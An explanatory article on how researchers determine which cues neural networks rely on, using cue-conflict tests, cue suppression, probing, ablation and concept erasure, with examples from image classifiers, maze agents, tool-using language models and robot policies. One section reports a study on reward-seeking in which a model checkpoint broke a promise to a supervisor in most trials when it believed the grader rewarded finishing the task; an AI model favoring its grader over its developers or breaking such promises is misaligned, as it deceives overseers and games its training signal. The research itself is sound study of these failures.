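# Cue-conflict tests and internal interventions as ways of finding which feature a neural network relies on

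## What it means for a network to rely on a cue

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as the name of an animal from a photograph or an agent's next move from a picture of a maze. Training adjusts the network until its outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right or, in reinforcement learning, until its moves earn a high reward. The input usually has several properties, called cues, that could guide the output. A network relies on a cue if changing the cue, in the input or inside the network, changes the output. Training often doesn't determine which cues the network relies on. If two cues agree in every training example, a network can get the same answers right using either one, so its accuracy on those examples is no evidence of which one it uses.

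In ordinary photographs of animals, shape and texture occur together. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A classifier that goes by shape and one that goes by texture will therefore score about equally well on such photographs, and testing them on more would not show which cue a classifier uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used altered images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the networks they tested mostly classified these by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the part of each image meant to supply texture also carries color and pieces of outline.

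The other standing example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. Even when the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner, so that the two no longer matched perfectly, the agent still used location as a stand-in for the cheese. It stopped doing so only once the region was quite large. One network from this work, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, has since become a test case for internal methods.

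### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. The numbers between input and output are called activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. The input is written x, the output f(x), and the activations at a chosen layer h(x), or h for short. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer about halfway through the maze network. That layer has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids ("channels") of 16 by 16 numbers.

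A list of d activations, h, is a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is another list of d numbers, w. The weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d, called a linear readout, measures how far the activations extend along that direction. Researchers work with directions because single units are often hard to interpret. One unit may respond strongly to several unrelated things, and in many networks a direction tracks a concept better than any unit does. The idea that directions represent concepts is called the "linear representation hypothesis". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, treats it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, which seems the right approach here.

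The internal methods examine or change the activations h. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a cue from h. If it succeeds well above chance, the cue is decodable. Ablation replaces some activations with an uninformative value (zero, an average or a random sample) to see what is lost. Concept erasure is ablation limited to the directions from which a cue can be decoded. For a single direction w, it replaces h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w. Activation patching replaces some activations with those the same network computes on a different, chosen input, such as the same maze with the cheese moved. A steering vector v is a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations or subtract from them to change behavior, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.

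### Four questions in one

"Does the network use the cue?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may mean any of these:

1. Is the cue present in the activations?
2. Does the output change when the cue changes in the input?
3. Does the output change when the cue's representation inside the network changes?
4. When two cues point to different outputs, which one does the output follow?

A toy classifier can distinguish them. Shape and texture each take the value +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The activation h₁ copies the shape, h₂ copies the texture, and the network classifies the picture as a cat if a weighted sum of the activations is positive. Network D has another activation, h₃, that also copies the shape. The changes in the table start from an ordinary picture of a cat, for which all four networks output +1.

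| Network | Output | Shape decodable? | Change when the input's shape becomes an elephant's | Change when only h₁ goes from +1 to −1 | Answer for cat shape with elephant texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₂ | yes | 0 | 0 | elephant |
| B | 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂ | yes | −0.6 | −0.6 | elephant |
| C | 0.7h₁ + 0.3h₂ | yes | −1.4 | −1.4 | cat |
| D | 0.35h₁ + 0.35h₃ + 0.3h₂ | yes | −1.4 | −0.7 | cat |

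On training pictures, where shape and texture agree, the four networks give the same outputs, +1 for every cat and −1 for every elephant. No statistic of their outputs on such pictures, including accuracy, can therefore distinguish them.

Shape is perfectly decodable in all four, including A, whose output does not depend on it. Real networks show the same thing less clearly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed an image classifier with random weights large letters made of small copies of another letter. A linear decoder recovered both the large letter and the small one from one of its layers with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Since the network was untrained, the decoder was using information about the image that survives random layers. They also trained networks on images in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. Color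 was then substantially more decodable than shape, and shape substantially more decodable than texture. This only suggests which cue the networks relied on, because decodability measures whether information about a cue is present.

Network B relies on shape as well as texture, even though its answer follows texture in every conflict. Altering the shape moves its output by 0.6, and on a plain silhouette, where texture is missing and h₂ is 0, it would still give the right answer from shape alone. Calling it a texture classifier would therefore be misleading, since a network can rely a good deal on a cue that loses in a conflict. In D, changing h₁ alone has half the effect of changing the shape in the input, because the second copy of the shape still contributes.

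Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made similar distinctions. They wrote separate tests for whether a network's answers respond correctly to changes in the input, whether a linear probe can find a concept in the representation, and whether removing the concept from the representation damages the answers that should depend on it. Their image models did well on the input changes, but the removal results left the question of causality open. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. The first is that a feature is statistically encoded, and one near the top is that intervening on the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway. The levels are explicitly not a chain in which each implies the next. This matches the toy case, where answering one question leaves the others largely open.

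### Changing the input and changing the inside

The input intervention compares two forward passes. Let x′ be the input x with one cue altered, from c to c′, and everything else left as it was. The effect of the cue on this input is

f(x′) − f(x).

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the average of this quantity over many images, and *CEBaB* (2022), on language models, distinguishes the effect on a single input from the average effect. The average can be zero even when the network relies on the cue for every input, because altering the cue may raise the output on half the inputs and lower it by the same amount on the rest.

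Leaving everything else as it was is the difficult part. The causal concept effect assumes that an experimenter can change one concept without changing any others, and the objection about color and outline in the elephant-skin images is that this assumption fails. Photographs rarely allow such an isolated change, but synthetic images make it easier. Lovering and Pavlick generated 1,000 sets of background properties, such as the positions and sizes of the objects, and rendered each set in every combination of the cues under study, so that the two images in a pair differed only in the cue and whatever follows directly from it.

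The internal intervention leaves the input alone. The experimenter runs the network on x up to the chosen layer, sets the activations there to a new value h′, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect is

f(x; h ← h′) − f(x).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of a network that works on a Boolean problem, where a positive output means "true". On the input [0, 1], its two intermediate activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, or "false". Setting the first activation to 1.34 and finishing the forward pass changes the output to 0.48, or "true". Ablation, concept erasure, patching and steering also replace activations and finish the forward pass, but they differ in how they choose the replacement h′.

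Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count the input as the activations of layer zero, which makes an input intervention an internal one at the earliest possible layer. How much of the cue's influence an edit catches depends on the layer. A trained classifier has no access to the animal except through the image, so a change to the image reaches the output by every route there is. An edit at a later layer reaches it only by the routes that run through the edited activations, as in network D. The experimenter also has to know or guess which activations carry the cue, because an edit in the wrong place will produce no effect even in a network that relies on the cue heavily. The choice of h′ can also create off-distribution activations, which no ordinary input would produce, and the later layers may respond to them in ways that are poor evidence of how the network normally works.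 A cat in elephant skin is an unusual input too, but there the network computes all of its own activations from an image that someone can look at.

Both interventions are causal experiments, because the experimenter sets a value, leaves the rest of the computation as it is, and compares the outputs. Probing is observational. The probe is a second model trained on activations that the first model has already produced, so running it changes nothing in the first model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method. Joshi and colleagues express the difference in Judea Pearl's causal notation. A probe gives evidence about whether p(y | h), the distribution of the output y given h, differs from p(y). An intervention gives evidence about p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of y after the experimenter sets h to h′.

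A unit can predict a network's output without affecting it. In Network A, h₁ predicts the output without error on training pictures because the shape it copies always agrees with the texture that determines the output, yet setting h₁ to any value does not change the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in networks trained to count objects in images, where patching some middle-layer activations changes the predicted count even though probes recover little about the count from them.

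### Why it matters: goal misgeneralization

An image classifier that relies on the wrong cue mislabels unusual pictures, while an agent that does so can pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations because that goal matched the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Under their formal definition, the agent earns low reward in the new environment, and its path there is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary rule. The maze agent meets this definition when it takes an efficient route to an empty corner.

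They consider this worse than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization as one way AI systems come to have goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. Its example is another agent from the same experiments, which learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels broke the agreement between the cues, and the agent then went for the coin far more often.

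When two goals fit the training data equally well, the data do not determine which one the agent will pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states as a lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may yield an agent that optimizes the different one on new inputs. The lemma establishes only that this may happen, and general rules about which cues networks prefer have not settled which goal an agent will pursue. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original target in color but not shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young also trained agents to find colored shapes in mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement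 Learning* (2026), but shape tended to influence their agents more than color did.

Measuring the particular agent does seem to work. Brown and Young placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object on three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. Knowing the latest training goal would not have been enough to predict these choices, since agents retrained on a second object still favored the color or shape of the first. In the maze network, the balance between cues even shifts from one maze to the next, and the same network heads for the cheese in some and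 for the corner in others.

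## Cue-conflict tests: making cues disagree in the input

When two cues both predict the right answer throughout the training data, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its skin, the most direct way to find out which one a network follows is to build inputs in which they disagree. The experimenter takes each cue from a different class, checks that the network recognizes each one on its own, and then records which class the network chooses when they conflict. If the cheese in a maze is usually in one corner during training, moving it elsewhere is the same kind of test.

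Testing each cue alone shows whether the network can recognize it. If a network can't recognize an elephant by its skin alone, then answering "cat" for a cat with elephant skin is no evidence that it prioritizes shape over texture. Ideally the check also covers the conflict inputs themselves, since combining two cues may make one of them unrecognizable. Much of the argument over the best-known conflict test is about whether this happened.

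### The original test of shape against texture

That test comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and truck. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of fur or a mass of bottles, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then combined objects and textures into 1,280 conflict images, 80 per category, by style transfer, which uses a network's activations to give an image the content of one picture and the style of another.

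They also tried removing the texture instead of replacing it. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider for line drawings. But the networks were trained on photographs and had never seen a line drawing, so they might have done worse because the images were unfamiliar, not because the texture was missing. Conflict images look more like photographs, and they contain both cues, so the network can use either.

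People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were all convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. They were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

The usual score for such a test is the shape bias:

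shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

Here n_shape is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape's class, and n_texture is the number for which it matches the texture's class. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

These figures describe networks trained on ordinary photographs, and different training changes them a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) also found that CNNs trained on conflict images learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs can be classified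 without much use of shape. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of them. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same design on the repainted images, its accuracy by this measure fell to 10%.

### What the score leaves out

The shape bias discards every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose four networks each classify 1,000 conflict images, with these invented results:

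| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 640 | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| F | 64 | 16 | 920 | 80% |
| G | 300 | 500 | 200 | 37.5% |
| H | 200 | 50 | 750 | 80% |

Networks E and F have the same shape bias, although E's answer matches the shape ten times as often. With 16 categories, random guessing would match the shape 62 or 63 times in 1,000, so F's 64 matches may have nothing to do with shape. If H is network G after further training, its shape bias has more than doubled even though it chooses the shape a third less often. The score rose only because texture choices fell by a larger proportion.

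Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a real case that resembles H. They gradually lowered the precision of the numbers stored in trained networks from 32 bits to 2, which made the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. On the original conflict images, shape bias rose as precision fell. But when they used their own images to measure the response to each cue separately, both responses had weakened.

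In the original test, many answers match neither cue and are discarded. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognize for both people and networks. Their check on single cues had covered the source pictures, before style transfer. Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their labels and found that, on average, the answer matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining three quarters. When they allowed only the test's preselected classes, the averages rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Restricting the permitted answers thus raised the shape bias calculated from these averages from 16% to 40%. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the options makes it count as having recognized the cat.

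The images also contain more texture than shape, because style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it. The rate at which a ResNet-50 chose texture increased linearly with the strength of the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also faded the background and found that shape bias rose steadily in every model. With the background gone, an ordinary ResNet-50 favored shape only slightly, while a ResNet-50 trained without labels, by a method called DINO, reached a shape bias of nearly 100%. The background therefore explains part of the preference for texture, and how much it explains seems to depend on the network and the details of the images.

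### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the forced choice between cues because a network may follow texture when it is conspicuous in a conflict image, yet still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore used cue suppression, which degrades one cue in ordinary images and divides the accuracy on the degraded images by the accuracy on the originals. A low score means that the network depended heavily on whatever the treatment removed.

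Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, meaning an object's overall outline and arrangement, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to gray removed color. Twenty people classified the same images by choosing from written category names. The researchers used names because they suspected that the essentially silhouette icons in the original experiment had biased people toward shape.

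| Accuracy kept after suppressing | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely most on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture, though modern training reduces their reliance on local shape. Networks trained on medical images relied more on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

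The table's comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, using edge similarity for shape, and local variance and fine detail for texture. The 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape by this measure, while the filter, at nearly the same setting as in the main experiment, left 52% of the texture. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between 28% and 80%. Shuffling may also damage texture in ways their measures miss. In a 224-pixel image, each piece of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling would break up a pattern with larger elements, such as a mass of bottles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression only reduces a cue and that the treatments introduce artifacts such as block edges.

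Even with perfect treatments, the two kinds of test could point to different cues in the same network. A conflict test measures priority, which is the cue the output follows when both are present and disagree, while suppression measures dependence, which is how much accuracy the network loses without a cue. Take a classifier that computes 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × texture and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat has a clear outline (shape = 1) but faint fur (texture = 0.2). Removing the texture leaves a sum of 0.4, but removing the shape leaves only 0.12, which a little noise could make negative, so suppression would show greater dependence on shape. If the cat's fur is instead replaced with elephant skin at full strength (texture = −1), the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the classifier answers "elephant", so the conflict test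 would show that texture has priority.

Suppression can also miss a network's reliance on a cue. Network B in the earlier toy example relies on both cues, but it gets every picture right when either one is missing, so its accuracy never falls. When two cues are redundant, a small drop in accuracy under suppression may only mean that the remaining cue was enough.

### Local shape and global shape

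Another part of the dispute is about the word "shape", which can mean an object's global shape or its local contours. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested these separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When they disrupted the global shape but kept local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for ordinary shapes. They also altered the local contours while keeping the global shape. People had no difficulty with these displays, but the networks could no longer classify them accurately.

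This fits the suppression results quite well. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle disturbed the overall arrangement, but only 28% when the finer grid broke up the parts. A network can depend on the curve of an ear without using the outline of the whole cat. It is partly a matter of definition whether that counts as relying on shape or on something closer to texture, and style transfer makes the distinction harder to draw because it carries over pieces of contour with the texture.

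Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, ran conflict and suppression on the same simple images. The training images, 28 pixels on a side, showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions, so that either cue was enough to classify them. Kayyam trained each type of network ten times on 5,000 images and tested it in four conditions:

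- shape and texture paired as in training;
- the pairing reversed, so that the cues conflict;
- texture only, covering the whole image;
- shape only, with the texture neutralized.

Accuracy was close to perfect with the familiar pairing of shape and texture. It fell sharply when the cues conflicted, because the answers followed the texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the single-cue test agreed. Kayyam found the same when repeating the study with textured versions of two standard small-image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The paper's abstract attributes earlier evidence for shape bias largely to reliance on local fragments.

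Using the same images for both tests removes much of the ambiguity, and the result is solid evidence that texture can dominate global shape even when shape is fully informative. However, the texture-only test favored texture by giving the network more of it than usual. The texture filled the whole image in that test but only the object in training.

Kayyam also argues that the bias is rooted in the architecture of CNNs and will persist until the architecture changes. This is harder to accept, because a plain network without convolutional filters in the same study also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The shape bias of 81% after training on repainted images also counts against so strong a claim, at least if "shape" includes local shape. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled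 Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, instead emphasize the training data, especially how reliably a simple cue predicts the label early in learning.

Another way to isolate global shape is to keep every local piece the same. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The two pictures contain identical patches, so a network that only tallies local content can't distinguish them. They tested 86 trained networks on nine categories of such objects and scored each network's success directly. Weakening a network's response to texture can raise its shape bias in a conflict test, but it can't by itself produce a good score on this test.

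### Rebuilding the images and the score

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the original test with a new benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. They selected ten classes that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They produced 300 images per class, 6,000 in total, that present shape or texture as purely as they could. When all labels were available, CNNs trained on ImageNet identified the correct class 46% of the time from shape and 63% of the time from texture.

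They also asked 88 people to identify the cues in both benchmarks and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For shape, agreement was 0.98 on the new images and 0.73 on the original ones. For texture, it was 0.80 on the new images and 0.29 on the original ones. The low texture score suggests that many of the original images lacked a clear texture cue, even for people.

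The new score uses the rank of the correct label in the network's full list of guesses. If r_i is the rank of the shape label for image i, then over N images

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N).

A correct label in second place counts 1/2, and one in hundredth place counts 1/100. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of both gives a relative preference, like the old shape bias, but the two separate numbers are still available and would distinguish network E from network F.

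The two benchmarks give different results for adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. Among ResNet-50s trained in various ways, adversarial training increased shape bias on the original test more than training that explicitly encouraged the use of shape. On the new images, adversarial training made no significant difference to preference between shape and texture (p = 0.49) and did not raise sensitivity to either cue. Researchers who used the original score to find networks that rely more on shape could have picked ones that had only become less responsive to texture.

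REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. The shape score and the texture score come from different classes, so comparing them partly means comparing the classes, such as clocks and coral, rather than the cues. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark mainly by checking that it agreed with their expectations about each training method, and those expectations could be wrong. The benchmark also measures how well a network uses each cue in its pure form, so it is closer to a single-cue test than to a conflict test. It gives good evidence about sensitivity to each cue, but it doesn't replace an experiment in which both cues are present and the network's answer can follow only one.

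### Conflicts for agents and language models

The same design works for any system trained on cues that agree. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematical problems, which usually call for code. They attached an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. In testing, they put the tag on mathematical problems, so that a cue associated with search appeared on a problem that called for code.

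Each problem appeared once with the tag and once without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. For a model trained without the tag, adding it increased searches by only 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% without the tag to 83.0% with it, because the model could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A conflict test on an agent should therefore record the intermediate choices as well as the final answer.

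Not every cue had this effect. Tags associated with programming, attached to the mathematical problems in training, barely increased the use of Python on the main set of factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue affects tool choice only if the model has learned to use the corresponding tool well, since its accuracy improved on the factual questions in training but not on the mathematics. The meaning of the tag apparently matters too, because the programming tags increased searches by at most 3.5 points even when attached to the factual questions, which the model did learn. The effect also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with factual questions. A cue that gave an instruction about the format of the answer increased searches on harder mathematics by 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions, by 11.7 points at a correlation of 80%, and not at all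 at 70%. Yang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulator, they trained each policy on two tasks that involved picking up a bowl, and filmed each task from its own camera angle, so the angle alone identified the task. They then gave each policy the instruction for one task with the camera angle from the other. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that matched the camera angle. The results below are for the largest difference in angle, and the "neither" column contains the remaining episodes.

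| Policy | Success on familiar pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

π0 followed the camera angle rather than the instruction. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, so a ratio like the shape bias would give it a perfect score for following instructions, even though it failed in 90% of the crossed episodes. The camera angle had evidently disrupted its behavior without steering it to the other bowl. The shape-bias formula leaves out the "neither" column, which is as informative as the other two.

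The outcome also depended on how strong the visual cue was. On a physical robot, SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in 17.5% of crossed trials when only the color of a cup identified the task, and in 100% when a blue towel in the background also identified it. A finding about which cue takes priority therefore applies to the two cues at the strengths tested, as it did for the textured background in the elephant-skin images.

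### A conflict between beliefs

Capable language models may also recognize a conflict in the prompt as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models try to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training, or the users and developers whose wishes the grader is supposed to reflect. In training, the grader usually agrees with the users and developers. When the researchers wrote a disagreement into the prompt, some models reasoned that it was a trap and therefore sided with the users or developers.

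They therefore put the conflict into what the model believes. They trained one copy of a model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards one style of code and the developers prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wants and never how AI models behave, so that the model would have no behavior to imitate. If f is a feature of the code, G the grader and D the opposing party, the measure is

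grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants not-f − rate of f when G wants not-f and D wants f.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The test must state both conflicting preferences. In early trials that stated only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so the results did not show whose preference the models were following.

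To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favored the grader. They found that training had moved this version toward favoring users.

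They then examined checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. When the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of trials. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise in 9%. An early checkpoint did so in 40% and 24% of trials, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

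Both sets of documents also had an effect unrelated to the conflict: they made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Only the difference between the two copies is therefore informative. A later checkpoint might also absorb documents better in general, but gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little over the run. This is good evidence that the model increasingly tended to follow the grader in particular, at least on these tasks. The method takes a lot of computation because every comparison needs its own further training. For the programming styles alone, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

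### What the losing cue may still do

A conflict test shows only which cue the network's answer matches, not whether the other cue is present in its activations. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that their networks mostly classified conflict images by texture even when a decoder could recover shape from the activations.

The test also doesn't show whether the network would use the losing cue on its own. When the standard ResNet-50 was tested on the original conflict images, about 78% of its answers that matched either cue matched the texture. On the images from Kim and colleagues, which present each cue separately, its relative preference for texture was 0.49, or almost even. The different images account for some of that change, but a network can evidently still make good use of a cue that usually loses when that cue appears alone. Predicting what a network will do when texture is missing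 therefore requires testing it without texture.

The most difficult objection is that conflict inputs may be too strange to show much about how a network treats ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues chose style transfer to keep the images close to photographs, but an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of their repainted ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% of the originals. Although those images were made with a faster form of style transfer than the conflict images, they suggest how much such processing can disturb a network. If the processing damages both cues in a conflict image, the network's choice may reflect which cue was damaged less.

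Some cue conflicts avoid much of this problem. In the robot experiments, every instruction and camera angle had appeared in training, and only their combination was new. An unfamiliar kind of image is therefore very unlikely to explain why π0 followed the camera angle in 99% of those episodes.

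## Ablation and concept erasure: removing a cue inside the network

To test whether a network needs a cue to recognize a photograph of a cat, an experimenter can ablate the activations that may carry the cue, replacing their values and checking whether the output changes. These activations can be single units, whole channels or directions in activation space. If the output changes, the network apparently needed those activations for this photograph, and otherwise it apparently didn't. Either conclusion can be wrong, partly because the result can depend on the replacement value.

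### Zero, mean and random replacement

Suppose an activation h is 11 for cat shapes and 9 for elephant shapes, and t is +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. The network computes (h − 10) + 0.5t and answers "cat" if the result is positive. For an ordinary cat the result is 1.5. Replacing h with zero gives −9.5, a very confident "elephant". Replacing h with its mean, 10, gives 0.5, which is still "cat". Replacing h with the value from a randomly chosen picture gives 1.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half.

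All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Zero ablation measures the effect of setting the activation to zero, which also removes the constant 10 that the next layer subtracts. Mean ablation measures the effect of removing the information about this particular picture. Random replacement measures the effect of substituting information about an unrelated picture, so the experimenter has to average over many samples. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, consider the mean sounder than zero where it is available, because later parts of a network may rely on an activation's usual value as a constant. The mean can still be off-distribution, as it is here, where no picture makes h equal 10.

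Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much the choice matters in a network small enough to test exhaustively. The network models the fruit fly's visual system, with wiring taken from a map of real fly neurons, and its training task was to estimate motion in video. It has 604 classes of connection between cell types. In ten trained copies, Dhawan replaced the signal through each connection in turn and measured the effect on two motion responses as

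e_j = (M − M_j) / M,

where M is the response of the intact network and M_j the response with connection j replaced. The replacement was zero, a mean from other movies, or the signal from the other response's movie. Dhawan listed the 20 connections with the largest effects under each replacement. On average, only five to seven connections appeared on all three lists.

The same exhaustive results can be used to check attribution methods, which estimate the effect of every ablation from gradients instead of running them all. Estimates from one such method, edge attribution patching, had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects of mean replacement when they were also built for mean replacement, but 0.126 when they were built for zero replacement. The mismatched estimates were still good at finding the most important connections. They ranked a top-20 connection above one outside the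 top 20 about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched estimates. A shortlist of important parts therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of replacement, but the sizes of the effects are not.

Replacing a value with its mean can also leave the cue in place. If an experimenter averages h over pictures of cats only, the supposedly uninformative value is 11, which still indicates a cat. The same problem arose when Dhawan replaced signals with their averages over the same movie and searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behavior with all the others held at these averages. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those sets contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had carried information about the movie into the network, so Dhawan's main results use averages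 from other movies.

### Projecting out the directions that predict a cue

Silencing whole units removes everything they carry, and a unit may carry several things. Concept erasure removes only the directions that predict the cue. The earlier formula for a single direction w extends to several directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix W:

h′ = Ph, with P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

Then Wh′ = 0, so linear classifiers that use those directions give the same answer for every input.

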